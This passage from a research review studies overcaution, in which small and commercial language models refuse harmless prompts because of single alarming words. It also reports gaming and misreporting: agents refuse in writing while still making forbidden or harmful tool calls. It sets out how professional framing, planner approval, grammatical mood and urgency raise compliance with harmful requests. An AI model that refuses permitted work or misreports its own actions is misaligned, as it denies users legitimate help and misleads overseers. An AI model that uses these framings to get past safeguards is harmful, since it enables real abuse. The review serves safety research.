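Here μ is the average shift across all prompts and words, A(p) is the extra shift for a particular prompt, B(w) is the extra shift for a particular word, and I(p, w) is the part that depends on the combination of prompt and word. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model used to develop the method, μ accounted for 30 percent of the total squared difference at one of the two positions examined, A for 32 percent, B for 15 percent and I for 23 percent.

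The shared part is twice as large as the differences between words, so most harm words push the model's state in a similar direction. But more than half of the total depends on the prompt, either alone or in combination with the word, so the same word's effect varies from prompt to prompt.

The researchers tested the direction on combinations where both the prompt and the word were new, because a direction fitted to one set of prompts and words might not apply to others. The harm word moved the state in the expected direction in 95 percent of these combinations. Larger movements tended to accompany larger increases in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after removing the average effects of each prompt and word.

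The researchers then changed the models' internal state directly. Adding one and a half times the average shift to prompts without a harm word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Subtracting the same amount from prompts that ended in a harm word removed 41 to 92 percent of the increase the word had caused. Random directions of the same size moved refusal by at most 2 points. This is strong evidence that the shared direction helps cause refusal in these models. It doesn't show that the direction responds only to words, since the harmful meaning of a whole request could move the state the same way.

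### Ranking 71,583 words

This direction let the researchers score a word without collecting hundreds of answers for it. They added each of 71,583 English words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the model's internal state. They say the model "fears" a high-scoring word, meaning only that the word raises refusal.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes score highest. "Hack" is in the 99th percentile and "bomb" in the 97th. In a second ranking, based on 40 ordinary, harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses, "bomb" falls to the 70th percentile and "hack" to the 49th. The rank correlation between the two lists is only 0.32, so a word's score depends heavily on the kind of prompt around it.

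The ten highest-scoring words on the second list still had a large effect on behavior. When the researchers added them to 20 new harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, refusal rose by 37 points more than it did with neutral words.

To test the main ranking, the researchers added 40 words from across its range to 64 new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Words from the bottom 1 percent lowered the refusal rate by 16.5 percentage points, and words from the top 1 percent raised it by 36.7. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the gap between the two ends was 32 to 71 points. These are probably close to the largest effects a single word can have, because prompts that a model refuses half the time are the easiest to move in either direction.

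The other models' rankings correlate only moderately with the first model's (rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76). Still, 60 words are in the top 1 percent for all eight models. The study did not test where these reactions come from, but training can create them. For example, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models became less willing to answer harmless prompts containing a keyword after training on examples that paired the keyword with refusals.

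Before using the ranking, the researchers had picked 24 words they expected to lower refusal, including words about authorization, education and professional work. None of the six groups of words clearly lowered refusal, and words about containment raised it by 7.5 points. This is consistent with the student competition data, where models more often refused prompts that mentioned authorization or a defensive role. If professional framing does make models comply, adding one reassuring word is probably not enough.

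### Larger models and commercial services

The word study covers small open models in English chats. The models had no tools, and the Qwen models ran with their written reasoning switched off. The effects might differ in an agent that plans a task and reads software output.

Evidence from closed models is weaker. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases for each of 2,000 prompts meant to be harmless and tested several models, including three from OpenAI. GPT-3.5-turbo refused 6.3 percent of the prompts, GPT-4o-mini 3.8 percent and o3 8.2 percent, and all three refused some prompts that closely resembled ones they accepted. However, the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". They also accepted paraphrases with similarity scores as low as 0.60, where identical sentences score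 1, so some of the apparent inconsistency could come from real differences in meaning.

Newer models over-refuse less on the older test sets, which leaves less to study. In August 2026, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The models had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal sets. The effect of a single word would be hard to detect on prompts that a model almost always answers, even if it still existed on more difficult ones.

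A commercial service may also block a request before the model can respond. Jordan recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals by the models. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake a classifier's block for a refusal by the model.

Refusal rates can differ greatly between services. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models, most of them leading ones at the time, the same 141 prompts about protein design, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Anthropic's models refused far more than most others. The paper attributes this more to the route through which users reach the models than to the models themselves, because 99.8 percent of those refusals had the same reason code. That evidence is suggestive but indirect, since a model can also give the same reason repeatedly. Either way, we can't infer from results on eight small open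 models how much a single word matters in a given commercial service.

### The vocabulary of safety datasets

If individual words affect refusal, a model's safety score depends partly on the vocabulary of the test. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in HarmBench and AdvBench combined. AdvBench is an older collection of 520 harmful requests.

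Openly criminal language is common on these lists. Some terms, such as "steal", are alarming on their own, while others become alarming in combination, as in "commit" followed by the name of a crime, or "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely state their intentions so plainly. This seems likely for careful attackers, but the word counts can't establish it because they don't include a sample of real attacks.

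Zhang and colleagues found that phrases such as "without getting caught" can matter more than single words. Deleting such a phrase from harmless prompts that the models had refused lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points, although the drop in Llama was too small to be clear. But these deletions usually changed the request. Neither judging model accepted more than 13 percent of the edited prompts as asking for the same thing as the originals. A stated wish to avoid detection is evidence of the user's purpose, so a model has good reason to consider it.

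The datasets also contain many near-copies. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of prompts within each set and counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45 percent of AdvBench was duplicated. At 0.99, where prompts are almost identical, the figure was over 11 percent.

Samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, served as a comparison. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of the mathematics sample. HarmBench had much less duplication than AdvBench, at 16 percent, but its matching mathematics sample had only 3.5 percent. The comparison is rough because mathematics problems tend to be longer and contain more incidental detail, which makes them easier to tell apart.

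Near-identical prompts, like repeated answers to one scenario, add little independent evidence. An analyst who bootstraps AdvBench results should therefore resample groups of similar prompts instead of single prompts.

Golchin and Wetter also found that compliance with harmful requests rises sharply when the requests contain none of this overt language. By contrast, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a pre-registered two-by-two test (one whose design was fixed in advance) in which harmful content predicted refusal more strongly than trigger words did. The logistic-regression coefficients were 5.12 for harmful content and 2.20 for trigger words.

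### Grammatical form

Besides changing the vocabulary of a request, a user can phrase it as a command, a question or a statement. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether this phrasing affects refusal in 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers began with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, all written as commands. A language model then rewrote each request in seven other grammatical forms, including questions in three tenses and passive sentences. Each tested model answered every harmful version ten times, and the researchers counted a failure if at least one answer gave harmful help. The form that weakened refusal most raised the failure rate by 15 to 71 percentage points compared with commands, depending on the model.

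Those figures cover ten attempts, so they overstate the effect on a single request. In Gemma-2 2B, a small model that the researchers studied more closely, the increase was 60 points over ten attempts and 24 points with one fixed answer per prompt. The researchers checked the grammar of samples by hand but did not report a separate test of whether every version kept its meaning. However, only answers that a guard model labelled harmful counted as failures, so harmless answers to milder questions should have been excluded.

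Klerings and colleagues tested whether the models still represent harm when a request's grammar changes. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states, using only commands, then tested it on all eight forms. It separated harmful from harmless requests with about 70 percent accuracy in each form, which suggests that the models still represent harm in the new forms. But that accuracy is only moderately better than chance (50 percent), so the classifier could have missed a small loss of this information.

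Strengthening an internal feature of Gemma-2 2B that responds to commands made the model refuse every harmful request not phrased as a command that it had previously answered. The model also refused 49 to 66 percent of the harmless look-alikes it had answered, depending on their form. Strengthening random features instead made it refuse only 18 percent of the harmful requests. The command feature therefore affects refusal causally, but more strongly when the request is harmful.

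Phrasing a request as a command isn't enough to make a model refuse it. Three models refused 90 to 99 percent of the harmful commands and 10 to 35 percent of the harmless look-alikes, but at most 1 percent of 60 everyday commands. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on harmful meaning and grammatical form together, and they attribute part of the problem to training data dominated by commands.

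Differences in grammar can also make experiments on routine framing hard to interpret. A blunt harmful request is often a command, while a work ticket may describe a problem or state what a team needs. If agents refuse the ticket less often, the cause could be its grammar rather than its professional appearance. Experimenters can rule this out by using the same grammatical form in both versions.

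### Whether a word effect means that the model ignores meaning

A model that judged requests by their meaning could still react to individual words, because a word that is more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones is evidence of harm. Suppose a word appears in 20 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. Seeing it should multiply the odds of harm by four. An ambiguous request with odds of 1 to 4 would move to even odds, which could reasonably change the model's decision. A plainly harmless request with odds of 1 to 10,000 would move only to 1 to 2,500, and the model should still answer it.

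Many of the prompts in the word study are ambiguous in this sense. OR-Bench's hard subset consists of prompts that earlier models refused, and the test of 40 words used prompts that the model refused about half the time. A large effect on such prompts doesn't mean the word would have mattered in a clear case. The 37-point increase in refusals on ordinary harmless prompts is harder to defend, since the model had almost never refused them before.

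Even there, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6 percent of the refusals. A stray word at the end of a prompt has no clear role, and the model seems to have interpreted it as changing the topic or style of the answer. It therefore misread the request rather than reacting to the one word and ignoring the rest.

When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B in a separate chat to name the accidental insertion, it did so reliably for 267 of the 321 harmful prompts with a word at the end. Refusal on those prompts still rose by 33 points. The model evidently had the information to disregard the word but did not use it when answering.

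XSTest also provides direct evidence that the models process words in context. Its safe and unsafe questions often both contain the word "kill", but the shared internal direction separated the two groups almost perfectly, with scores from 0.94 to 0.998 across the models, where 0.5 is chance. A mechanism that detected only the word would have scored close to chance on questions that contain it.

The synonym results show that the models don't judge requests by meaning alone. Replacing a word without changing the request lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points among the swaps that both judging models accepted. Most refusals didn't depend solely on the replaced word, however. In the run guided by the word ranking, Qwen3.5-27B refused 90 percent of the harmless prompts before the swap and 61 percent afterwards. Other alarming words may have remained in those prompts, so the remaining refusals can't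 all be counted as reactions to meaning.

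## Topic words against the requested action in tool calls

The word experiments measured written answers in an ordinary chat. An agent also has to decide whether to use a tool, and Nawal and colleagues tested which part of a harmful request affects that decision. They gave seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a request, a web address and a single tool that could fetch the page. The models had to decide whether to use the tool before reading any of the page's content.

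The requests came from 296 HarmBench behaviours, each with its own address. Individual models fetched the page for 8 to 90 percent of these requests. When asked only to summarize the same page, they fetched it 95 to 100 percent of the time, so the lower rates on harmful requests don't come from a general inability to use the tool.

### Eight versions of each request

The experiment splits each request into its topic, the requested action and a specificity phrase, such as "step by step". Only 147 of the 296 behaviours could be split this way. Most of the others were requests for copyrighted text or depended on a background passage.

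GPT-4o marked one phrase each for the topic, the action and the specificity, then wrote the edited versions. It replaced the topic with a generic phrase, replaced the action with a neutral one such as "describe" or "discuss", and deleted the specificity phrase. Each part was either original or neutralized, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the unedited request. A program checked that each version kept exactly the original phrases it was supposed to keep.

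Let ρ(t, a, s) be the share of requests for which a model calls the tool. The letters stand for topic, action and specificity, with 1 for the original part and 0 for the neutralized one. The effect of the action is

Action effect = ¼ × Σ [ρ(t, 0, s) − ρ(t, 1, s)]

where the sum covers the four combinations of t and s. The effects of topic and specificity have the same form. A positive effect means that the original, harmful part made the model call the tool less often.

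| Rest of the request | Calls with neutral action | Calls with harmful action | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and specificity neutralized | 86.3% | 74.0% | 12.3 |
| Original topic only | 84.8% | 66.3% | 18.5 |
| Original specificity only | 83.3% | 70.6% | 12.7 |
| Original topic and specificity | 81.6% | 48.8% | 32.8 |

These are averages over the seven open models. The four differences average 19 points, so the action lowered the call rate by 19 points on average. By the same calculation, the topic lowered it by 8 points and specificity by 7.

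Restoring the harmful topic had little effect on whether the models used the tool unless the requested action was also harmful. It lowered the average call rate by less than 2 points when the action was neutral, but by 8 points when the action was harmful, or 22 if the specificity phrase was present too. Log-odds calculated from these averages show the same pattern, with a drop of 0.12 for a neutral action and 0.37 for a harmful one, or 0.92 with the specificity phrase.

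The original requests may distort these results. They are the only versions that GPT-4o did not write, and because HarmBench has been public since 2024, some models' training data may include their exact wording. Without the comparisons that involve an original request, the effects fall to 14.5 points for the action, 3.6 for the topic and 3.2 for specificity, so the action still has by far the largest effect.

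Errors in dividing the requests don't explain the result either. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave usable judgments on 134 of the divisions. It accepted 98 percent of the topic labels and 86 percent of the action labels, but only 72 percent of the specificity labels. Among the 86 requests where it accepted all three labels, the action had an effect of 19.1 points, the topic 7.8 and specificity 7.1.

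### Differences between models

The effects behind this average differ greatly between models. The table gives them in percentage points, calculated from the call rates that Nawal and colleagues report. The last three rows are closed commercial models, which the researchers tested on the same requests.

| Model | Action | Topic | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.1 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
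| Granite-3.1-8B | 35.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 10.9 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −6.1 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.0 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 38.8 | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 14.1 | 7.9 |

The action has the largest effect in six of the seven open models and all three closed ones. The order of topic and specificity varies more across models, with specificity mattering more in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Mistral-Nemo-12B shows almost no effect from any of the three because it already called the tool for 96 percent of the original requests.

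In Mistral-7B, the action has the opposite effect. The model called the tool for 7.5 percent of the fully neutralized requests, 21.1 percent of those with only the harmful action restored, and none of the complete original requests. But it fetched the page 95 percent of the time when asked to summarize it. It seems to use the tool mainly when the request is plainly about the page and to answer from memory otherwise, so its call rate is a poor measure of its caution.

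### A harmful topic with a harmless goal

The researchers also kept the topic and changed the goal. GPT-4o rewrote all 296 behaviours as harmless protective, educational, fact-checking or counter-messaging tasks. The web address and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Six models called the tool for 99.7 to 100 percent of these requests, compared with 44 to 90 percent of the harmful originals. Mistral-7B called it for 33.4 percent.

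This is strong evidence that dangerous topic words alone do not trigger refusal. If the name of a drug or weapon were enough, the models should have withheld many of these calls too. Words for harmful actions could still be the trigger, because the rewriting removed those words along with the harmful goal.

Protective vocabulary could also have reassured the models. That seems less likely because the word study found no group of reassuring words that clearly lowered refusal. However, that study tested other models in a chat without tools.

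In a monitoring experiment from the same study, the researchers trained a simple classifier on short strings of letters in the requests. It caught 98 to 99 percent of the harmful requests for which the models had called the tool, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of harmless ones, including the protective rewrites. The vocabulary therefore differed enough for a program with no grasp of meaning to tell the two kinds of request apart. The models may have relied on those differences too, though this result doesn't show that they did.

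### What the edits changed together

The edits changed meaning and vocabulary together. For example, replacing instructions for producing a drug with a description of the drug removes both the harm and words with harmful associations. A model that responded only to meaning and a model that responded only to action words would both call the tool more often after this edit. The 19 points therefore measure sensitivity to the action as a whole and can't be divided into separate effects of meaning and wording.

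The synonym tests give a rough idea of how much wording alone might contribute. Replacing one word in a harmful chat prompt, without changing the request, lowered refusal by 1 to 10 points. That is less than the 19-point effect, but the synonym tests used different models and measured a different behavior, and an action phrase can contain several charged words.

Awkward phrasing is a less convincing explanation. The edited versions were more likely than the originals to sound odd, yet the models called the tool more often for them. If awkwardness discourages tool use, it would have made the measured effect smaller. Vagueness is a more serious concern, because a model may need to open a page to find out what to describe, but can often answer a specific request from memory.

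Another possible explanation is that a neutral action suits the tool better. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) reports that models call an irrelevant tool more often when the structure of the request matches the tool's. Describing a topic from a web page is an obvious use for a page-fetching tool, while some harmful actions fit it less well. The protective rewrites are evidence against both this explanation and vagueness. They kept a specific topic and included writing tasks such as counter-messaging, but six models still called the tool almost every time.

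The fixed address can reveal the topic even after GPT-4o has removed the topic phrase. The addresses come from the same team's earlier collection, described in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). One address in that collection spells out the false claim that the page debunks. The 8-point effect is therefore the effect of naming the topic again in the request, and may understate the effect of the topic itself. However, six of the seven models called the tool for at least 98 percent of fully neutralized requests with these addresses, so the addresses alone rarely stopped these models from calling it.

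The factorial experiment also didn't directly test operational framing, because none of the edits added a job title, a work ticket or a business reason. The results suggest that most of these models respond to the requested action when it is stated openly, but they don't show whether those models would still recognize it in a professional-looking request.

### Harm with and without a call

Since some models withheld the call but answered from memory, the researchers scored the answers in both cases:

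P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(harm | call) is the share of harmful answers among the cases where the model called the tool.

Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8 percent of the harmful requests, and all 23 of the resulting answers were harmful. It also gave harmful answers in 64.5 percent of the 273 cases without a call, which contributed 59.5 percentage points to its total harm rate of 67.2 percent. A test that scored only the answers after a tool call would therefore have missed most of the harm.

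Across the seven models, harmful answers given without a tool call add 11.2 percentage points to the average harm rate. About three quarters of that comes from Mistral-7B. For the other six models, the average increase is 3.2 points, and the two standard Llama models gave no such answers.

The models gave harmful answers after 74.5 percent of their calls, averaged across models. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. With a cutoff of 4, which requires explicitly prohibited content, the average falls to 59.5 percent. These rates are specific to the pages in the experiment, because the researchers chose the page for each request that most supported the harmful behavior.

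Once a model has fetched a page, the page's topic can make a harmful answer more likely. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, eight open models answered harmful requests with and without a fetched page, and a judge scored the answers on the same five-point scale. Harmfulness averaged 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a page on the harmful topic and 1.72 with an unrelated one. Even pages with warnings against the behavior raised the average to 2.25.

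The researchers suggest that a relevant page leads the model to use related knowledge from its training in its answer. They found that masking topic keywords in the warning pages restored refusals, which supports this explanation. Topic words in the request made most models slightly less likely to fetch the page, but topic words in the fetched page seem to have made a harmful answer more likely.

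### Refusing in writing while making the call

The seven models in the factorial study called the tool for 1,274 of the harmful requests. In 33.6 percent of these cases, the model also refused in the same turn, writing that the request was harmful. The rate was zero for Mistral-7B, 11.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 43 to 47 percent for Hermes-3, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. The tool had not yet returned the page, so these models could not have read it before deciding to refuse.

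Fetching a page does little harm by itself, and may be useful if the agent needs to check whether material is dangerous. The mismatch is more serious when the tool exposes private records or makes a payment. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), the earlier evidence for this mismatch, gave six leading models of the time simulated tools in six areas, including finance, law and medicine. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as retrieving patient records. Most of the harmful scenarios used known techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, unlike the plain requests in the factorial study.

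Cartagena and Teixeira counted runs in which the model made at least one forbidden call, then refused in its final message without revealing private data. GPT-5.2 did this in 21 percent of harmful runs with neutral standing instructions and 28 percent with instructions that encouraged tool use. With the instructions that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79.3 percent) accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7.2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

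Models sometimes refused in writing but made the forbidden call anyway. Standing instructions that stressed safety made this less common, but 219 cases remained, with at least one in every model. Nearly half came from the legal scenarios, even though models made forbidden calls less often there than in most other areas. The researchers attribute this to the language of privilege and confidentiality, which reliably triggered written refusals without preventing the calls. If so, wording may affect what a model writes more than what it does. The comparison is only suggestive, because the legal scenarios also involved different tasks and tools.

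Some of the 219 cases are ambiguous because the scoring used only the final message, which came after all the tool calls. A model might have retrieved the records, recognized the problem and then declined to reveal them. That is better than leaking the data, but the refusal came too late to prevent the forbidden access. Cartagena and Teixeira note that 167 of the cases involved a single forbidden call, which they consider hard to explain as exploration.

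More recent models still show the split between written refusal and harmful action, though the rate varies by model. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on unethical workplace requests in five languages. The tools had neutral names, because a name that described a crime could make a model refuse on the word alone. In 16,822 cases, the model made a substantive call to a tool that could do more than read data. In 8.57 percent of those cases, it took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in writing. The share was 50 percent for Llama-4-Scout. Three closed models, Claude-Haiku-4.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4, made no substantive calls to such tools, so the split could not occur.

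The exact rate is uncertain. In a check against one person's labels, a third of the cases that the judging model put in this category did not belong there, and it missed others. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.9 percent, with an interval from 4.9 to 24.1 percent. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the tool calls in a simulated company, 69 percent of those that came with a refusal or objection changed the company's files, records or settings.

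Gupta and colleagues measured a related gap by comparing separate chat and tool runs. Of the harmful requests that their five models refused in chat, 10 to 52 percent led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Because the runs were separate, these figures don't show that the models refused and acted in the same turn. The requests were also worded differently in the two settings.

Written refusals and tool calls are still connected, since training on written refusals alone also reduced harmful calls in some models in the factorial study. But the connection is too weak to treat a written refusal as evidence that an agent withheld the call.

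## Harmful requests presented as professional work

Real attackers disguise harmful requests as ordinary assignments. The factorial tool-call experiment did not test such disguises. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that hackers used Claude against about thirty organizations after presenting the work as legitimate security testing. A single case can't show which part of a disguise matters, so researchers have to construct disguised requests and vary the parts of the disguise.

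### A planner, an executor and implied approval

In some agent systems, one model (the planner) turns the user's request into steps and another (the executor) carries them out. If such a system complies with more harmful requests than a single model does, the cause could be the wording of the request, the planner's failure to refuse it, or an executor that treats the plan as already approved. Liu and colleagues designed five conditions to tell these causes apart.

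The researchers wrote 30 harmful scenarios about data theft, unauthorized access, misuse of computing resources, privacy violations, financial fraud and sabotage. Each scenario has a blunt version and one that reads like a work task. Because the researchers wrote both versions, the experiment measures how models respond to requests that an attacker has disguised, not whether planners disguise requests on their own. In the two approval conditions, the executor's standing instructions said that the planner had validated and approved the task.

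Claude Haiku 4.5 planned for three of the executors, and GPT-4o-mini planned for Claude. The executors had no tools, so an answer counts as compliance if the model acted out the task in text or gave detailed instructions for it. Each rate in the table covers 90 answers, three per scenario.

| What the executor receives | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
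| Blunt request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Work-like request | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Plan for the work-like request | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Plan for the blunt request, with approval | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Plan for the work-like request, with approval | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

With C for the compliance rate, the team calculated three differences:

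Reframing = C(work-like request) − C(blunt request)

Planner = C(plan for work-like request) − C(work-like request)

Approval = C(plan for work-like request, with approval) − C(plan for work-like request)

The effects of reframing, the planner and approval add up to the gap between the first and last rows. Gemini looked safest on blunt requests, with 8.9 percent compliance, but reached 38.9 percent in the last row. Reframing contributed 14.4 percentage points of that rise, the planner 4.5 and approval 11.1. GPT-4o-mini started and ended at 43.3 percent because a 21-point rise from reframing and a 23-point fall from the planner nearly cancelled out.

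These differences leave out the plan for the blunt request, but it matters for Gemini. With approval, Gemini complied with 37.8 percent of those plans, only about 1 point less than for the work-like version. The attacker's professional wording therefore added little once a plan and an approval were in place. Perhaps a numbered list of steps already makes a harmful request look like ordinary work.

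### How secure the reframing effect is

In the direct comparison, reframing raised compliance in all four models, but with only 30 scenarios, none of the 12 differences (three for each model) stayed statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues then added 84 scenarios from four existing test sets, including AgentHarm, and ran everything again. Across all 114 scenarios, reframing raised compliance by 16.1 points in both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and by 23.7 in DeepSeek. For Claude the difference was 0.3 points (95 percent interval −5.0 to 5.6), so any effect on its compliance as an executor is probably small.

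These are small, inexpensive models, but greater size alone doesn't seem to protect against reframing. In the original 30 scenarios, the larger GPT-4o complied with 33.3 percent of the blunt requests and 61.1 percent of those presented as professional work.

A more basic problem is that some of the work-like versions omit the detail that made the blunt version harmful, such as the fact that the person receiving access is an attacker. A model that complies may have missed the harm because the request no longer mentions it. When a language model compared the 84 added pairs, it rated 74 as equivalent, 8 as partly equivalent and 2 as different. This is somewhat reassuring, but the judge could use the blunt version to interpret the harmless-looking one, while the executor sees only one version.

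The size of the effect also depends on which model grades the answers. GPT-4o-mini graded them and counted more as compliance than Gemini or Claude did. In a smaller sample with one answer per scenario, the reframing effect on GPT-4o-mini was +26.7 points by its own grading, +23.3 by Gemini's and −3.3 by Claude's. DeepSeek's result is the most reliable, at 13 to 16 points under all three judges.

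### What the planner and the approval contribute

Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's protective effect mainly to refusal. In a sample of 30 blunt requests, GPT-4o-mini complied in 1 of the 16 cases where the Claude planner had refused and in 11 of the 14 (78.6 percent) where the planner had written steps. Because the latter rate is higher than the 64.4 percent for work-like requests without a planner, the researchers conclude that a plan can make the executor more compliant. The evidence for this is weak because there were only 14 cases, the planner had probably already refused the most obviously harmful scenarios, and the executor's instructions also described the steps as approved.

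Refusals can't explain most of the 23-point fall in the main experiment either. The fall was in compliance with work-like requests, and the Claude planner refused only 8.9 percent of those, compared with 46.7 percent of the blunt ones. Even if every refusal had prevented an act of compliance, refusals would account for only 8.9 points. Something else in the plans must have lowered compliance, perhaps caveats that the planner added.

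Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to resist reframing as an executor, since its compliance hardly changed, but reframing cut its refusals as a planner by 38 points. A model that only has to write steps for another model may be less inclined to object, though the experiment didn't test this.

The approval sentence had no consistent effect across models. It raised compliance by 11 points in Gemini and 16 in DeepSeek, made little difference in GPT-4o-mini, and lowered it by 17 in Claude. In a further test on work-like requests, the researchers replaced the approval sentence with an instruction to evaluate the task independently. Compliance fell from 60 to 13.3 percent in GPT-4o-mini and from 60 to 23.3 percent in DeepSeek.

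Most of the improvement seems to come from telling the executor to check the task rather than from removing the approval sentence. A neutral instruction to process the task, with no mention of approval, raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance to 70 percent and lowered DeepSeek's to 46.7 percent. The test used only harmful tasks, so we don't know how much legitimate work a sceptical executor would refuse.

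### Seven areas of harm

Bugaud covered a wider range of harms, with 20 scenarios in each of seven areas. Each scenario had two prompts, a request for help with the harm and a request for an analysis of it. Five open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters answered every prompt three times, for a total of 4,200 answers.

The table shows the results for prompts that asked for help. A judging model scored the harmful guidance in each answer from 1 to 5, and Bugaud counted scores of 3 or more as compliance.

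| Area | Open models | Open models, cutoff of 4 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Science fraud | 69.7% | 21.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 56.7% | 9.4% |

Within labour abuses, compliance ranged from 0 percent for migrant exploitation to 84.4 percent for worker surveillance. With the stricter cutoff, compliance across the whole labour area drops to 5.7 percent, so most of the guidance there was moderately harmful. The surveillance area has much higher compliance than the other areas at either cutoff.

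Bugaud suggests that professional framing explains much of this pattern. Of the 140 prompts that asked for help, 47 percent used engineering language, 24 percent used optimization language, 81 percent included a claimed office or job, and 18 percent cited standard practice. Many combined several of these. The surveillance and science-fraud prompts often combined engineering language with a claimed role. In the four areas with the lowest compliance, most prompts included a claimed role but named the crime in plain legal terms.

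This is weak evidence about framing. One person sorted the prompts, after the experiment, and no scenario appears both with and without a given type of framing, so the topic, the law and the vocabulary change with the framing. Bugaud also chose the areas partly for their legal status in the United States. Trafficking, corruption, environmental crime and election manipulation have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies, while surveillance and science fraud don't. A model might help design a system for monitoring workers because it has learned that such systems are often lawful, whether or not the request sounds like engineering.

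Bugaud argues that engineering language and claimed roles are the most natural explanations for the gap within labour, because the prompts share the same harm words and the same law. That describes the two prompts for a single scenario, but the gap from 0 to 84.4 percent is between different scenarios, which don't all fall under the same law. By Bugaud's own account, trafficking law covers the exploitation of migrants, while worker surveillance is unregulated. Claimed roles are also a poor explanation because they were common even in the areas where models refused most.

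Closed models complied far less. Bugaud gave the same scenarios to five of them through the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Average compliance was 12.6 percent for GPT-4.1, 9.0 for GPT-5.2, 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. Copilot adds its own instructions and filters, so the models might comply more without it. Some rates were also well above these averages, such as GPT-5.2's 40.4 percent on science fraud, although upstream filters blocked many of its prompts and left a small sample. Still, Opus 4.7 complied with only a handful of these prompts, which suggests that professional framing is not enough to defeat refusal in general.

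### Roles, urgency and missing facts

Experiments that change one feature at a time are better evidence. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) used 52 harmful tasks in Korean, each with a harmless counterpart, and put every task in six forms. One form was neutral. The other five each added a fixed opening phrase that made the request polite, indirect, authoritative or urgent, or had the user accept responsibility. The study tested three Qwen3 models on the tasks with simulated tools.

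| Unsafe tool use on harmful tasks | Neutral | Authority | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 5.1% | 15.4% |

Claimed authority made little difference. Urgency made a larger difference, but the urgent form also included an instruction to skip procedural checks. When Kim removed that instruction and compared the urgent form with a neutral phrase of similar length, the differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The agents also saw a label that named the form of each harmful request, so the wording was not the only cue.

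Some of the differences may arise because the wording changes how often an agent completes any task, harmful or not. Qwen3-8B completed only 11.5 percent of the harmless tasks in the neutral form but 78.8 percent with a claim of authority. Its perfect record on neutral harmful requests may therefore mean only that it rarely completed anything in that form. An opening phrase that makes an agent more likely to act will also give it more chances to act harmfully.

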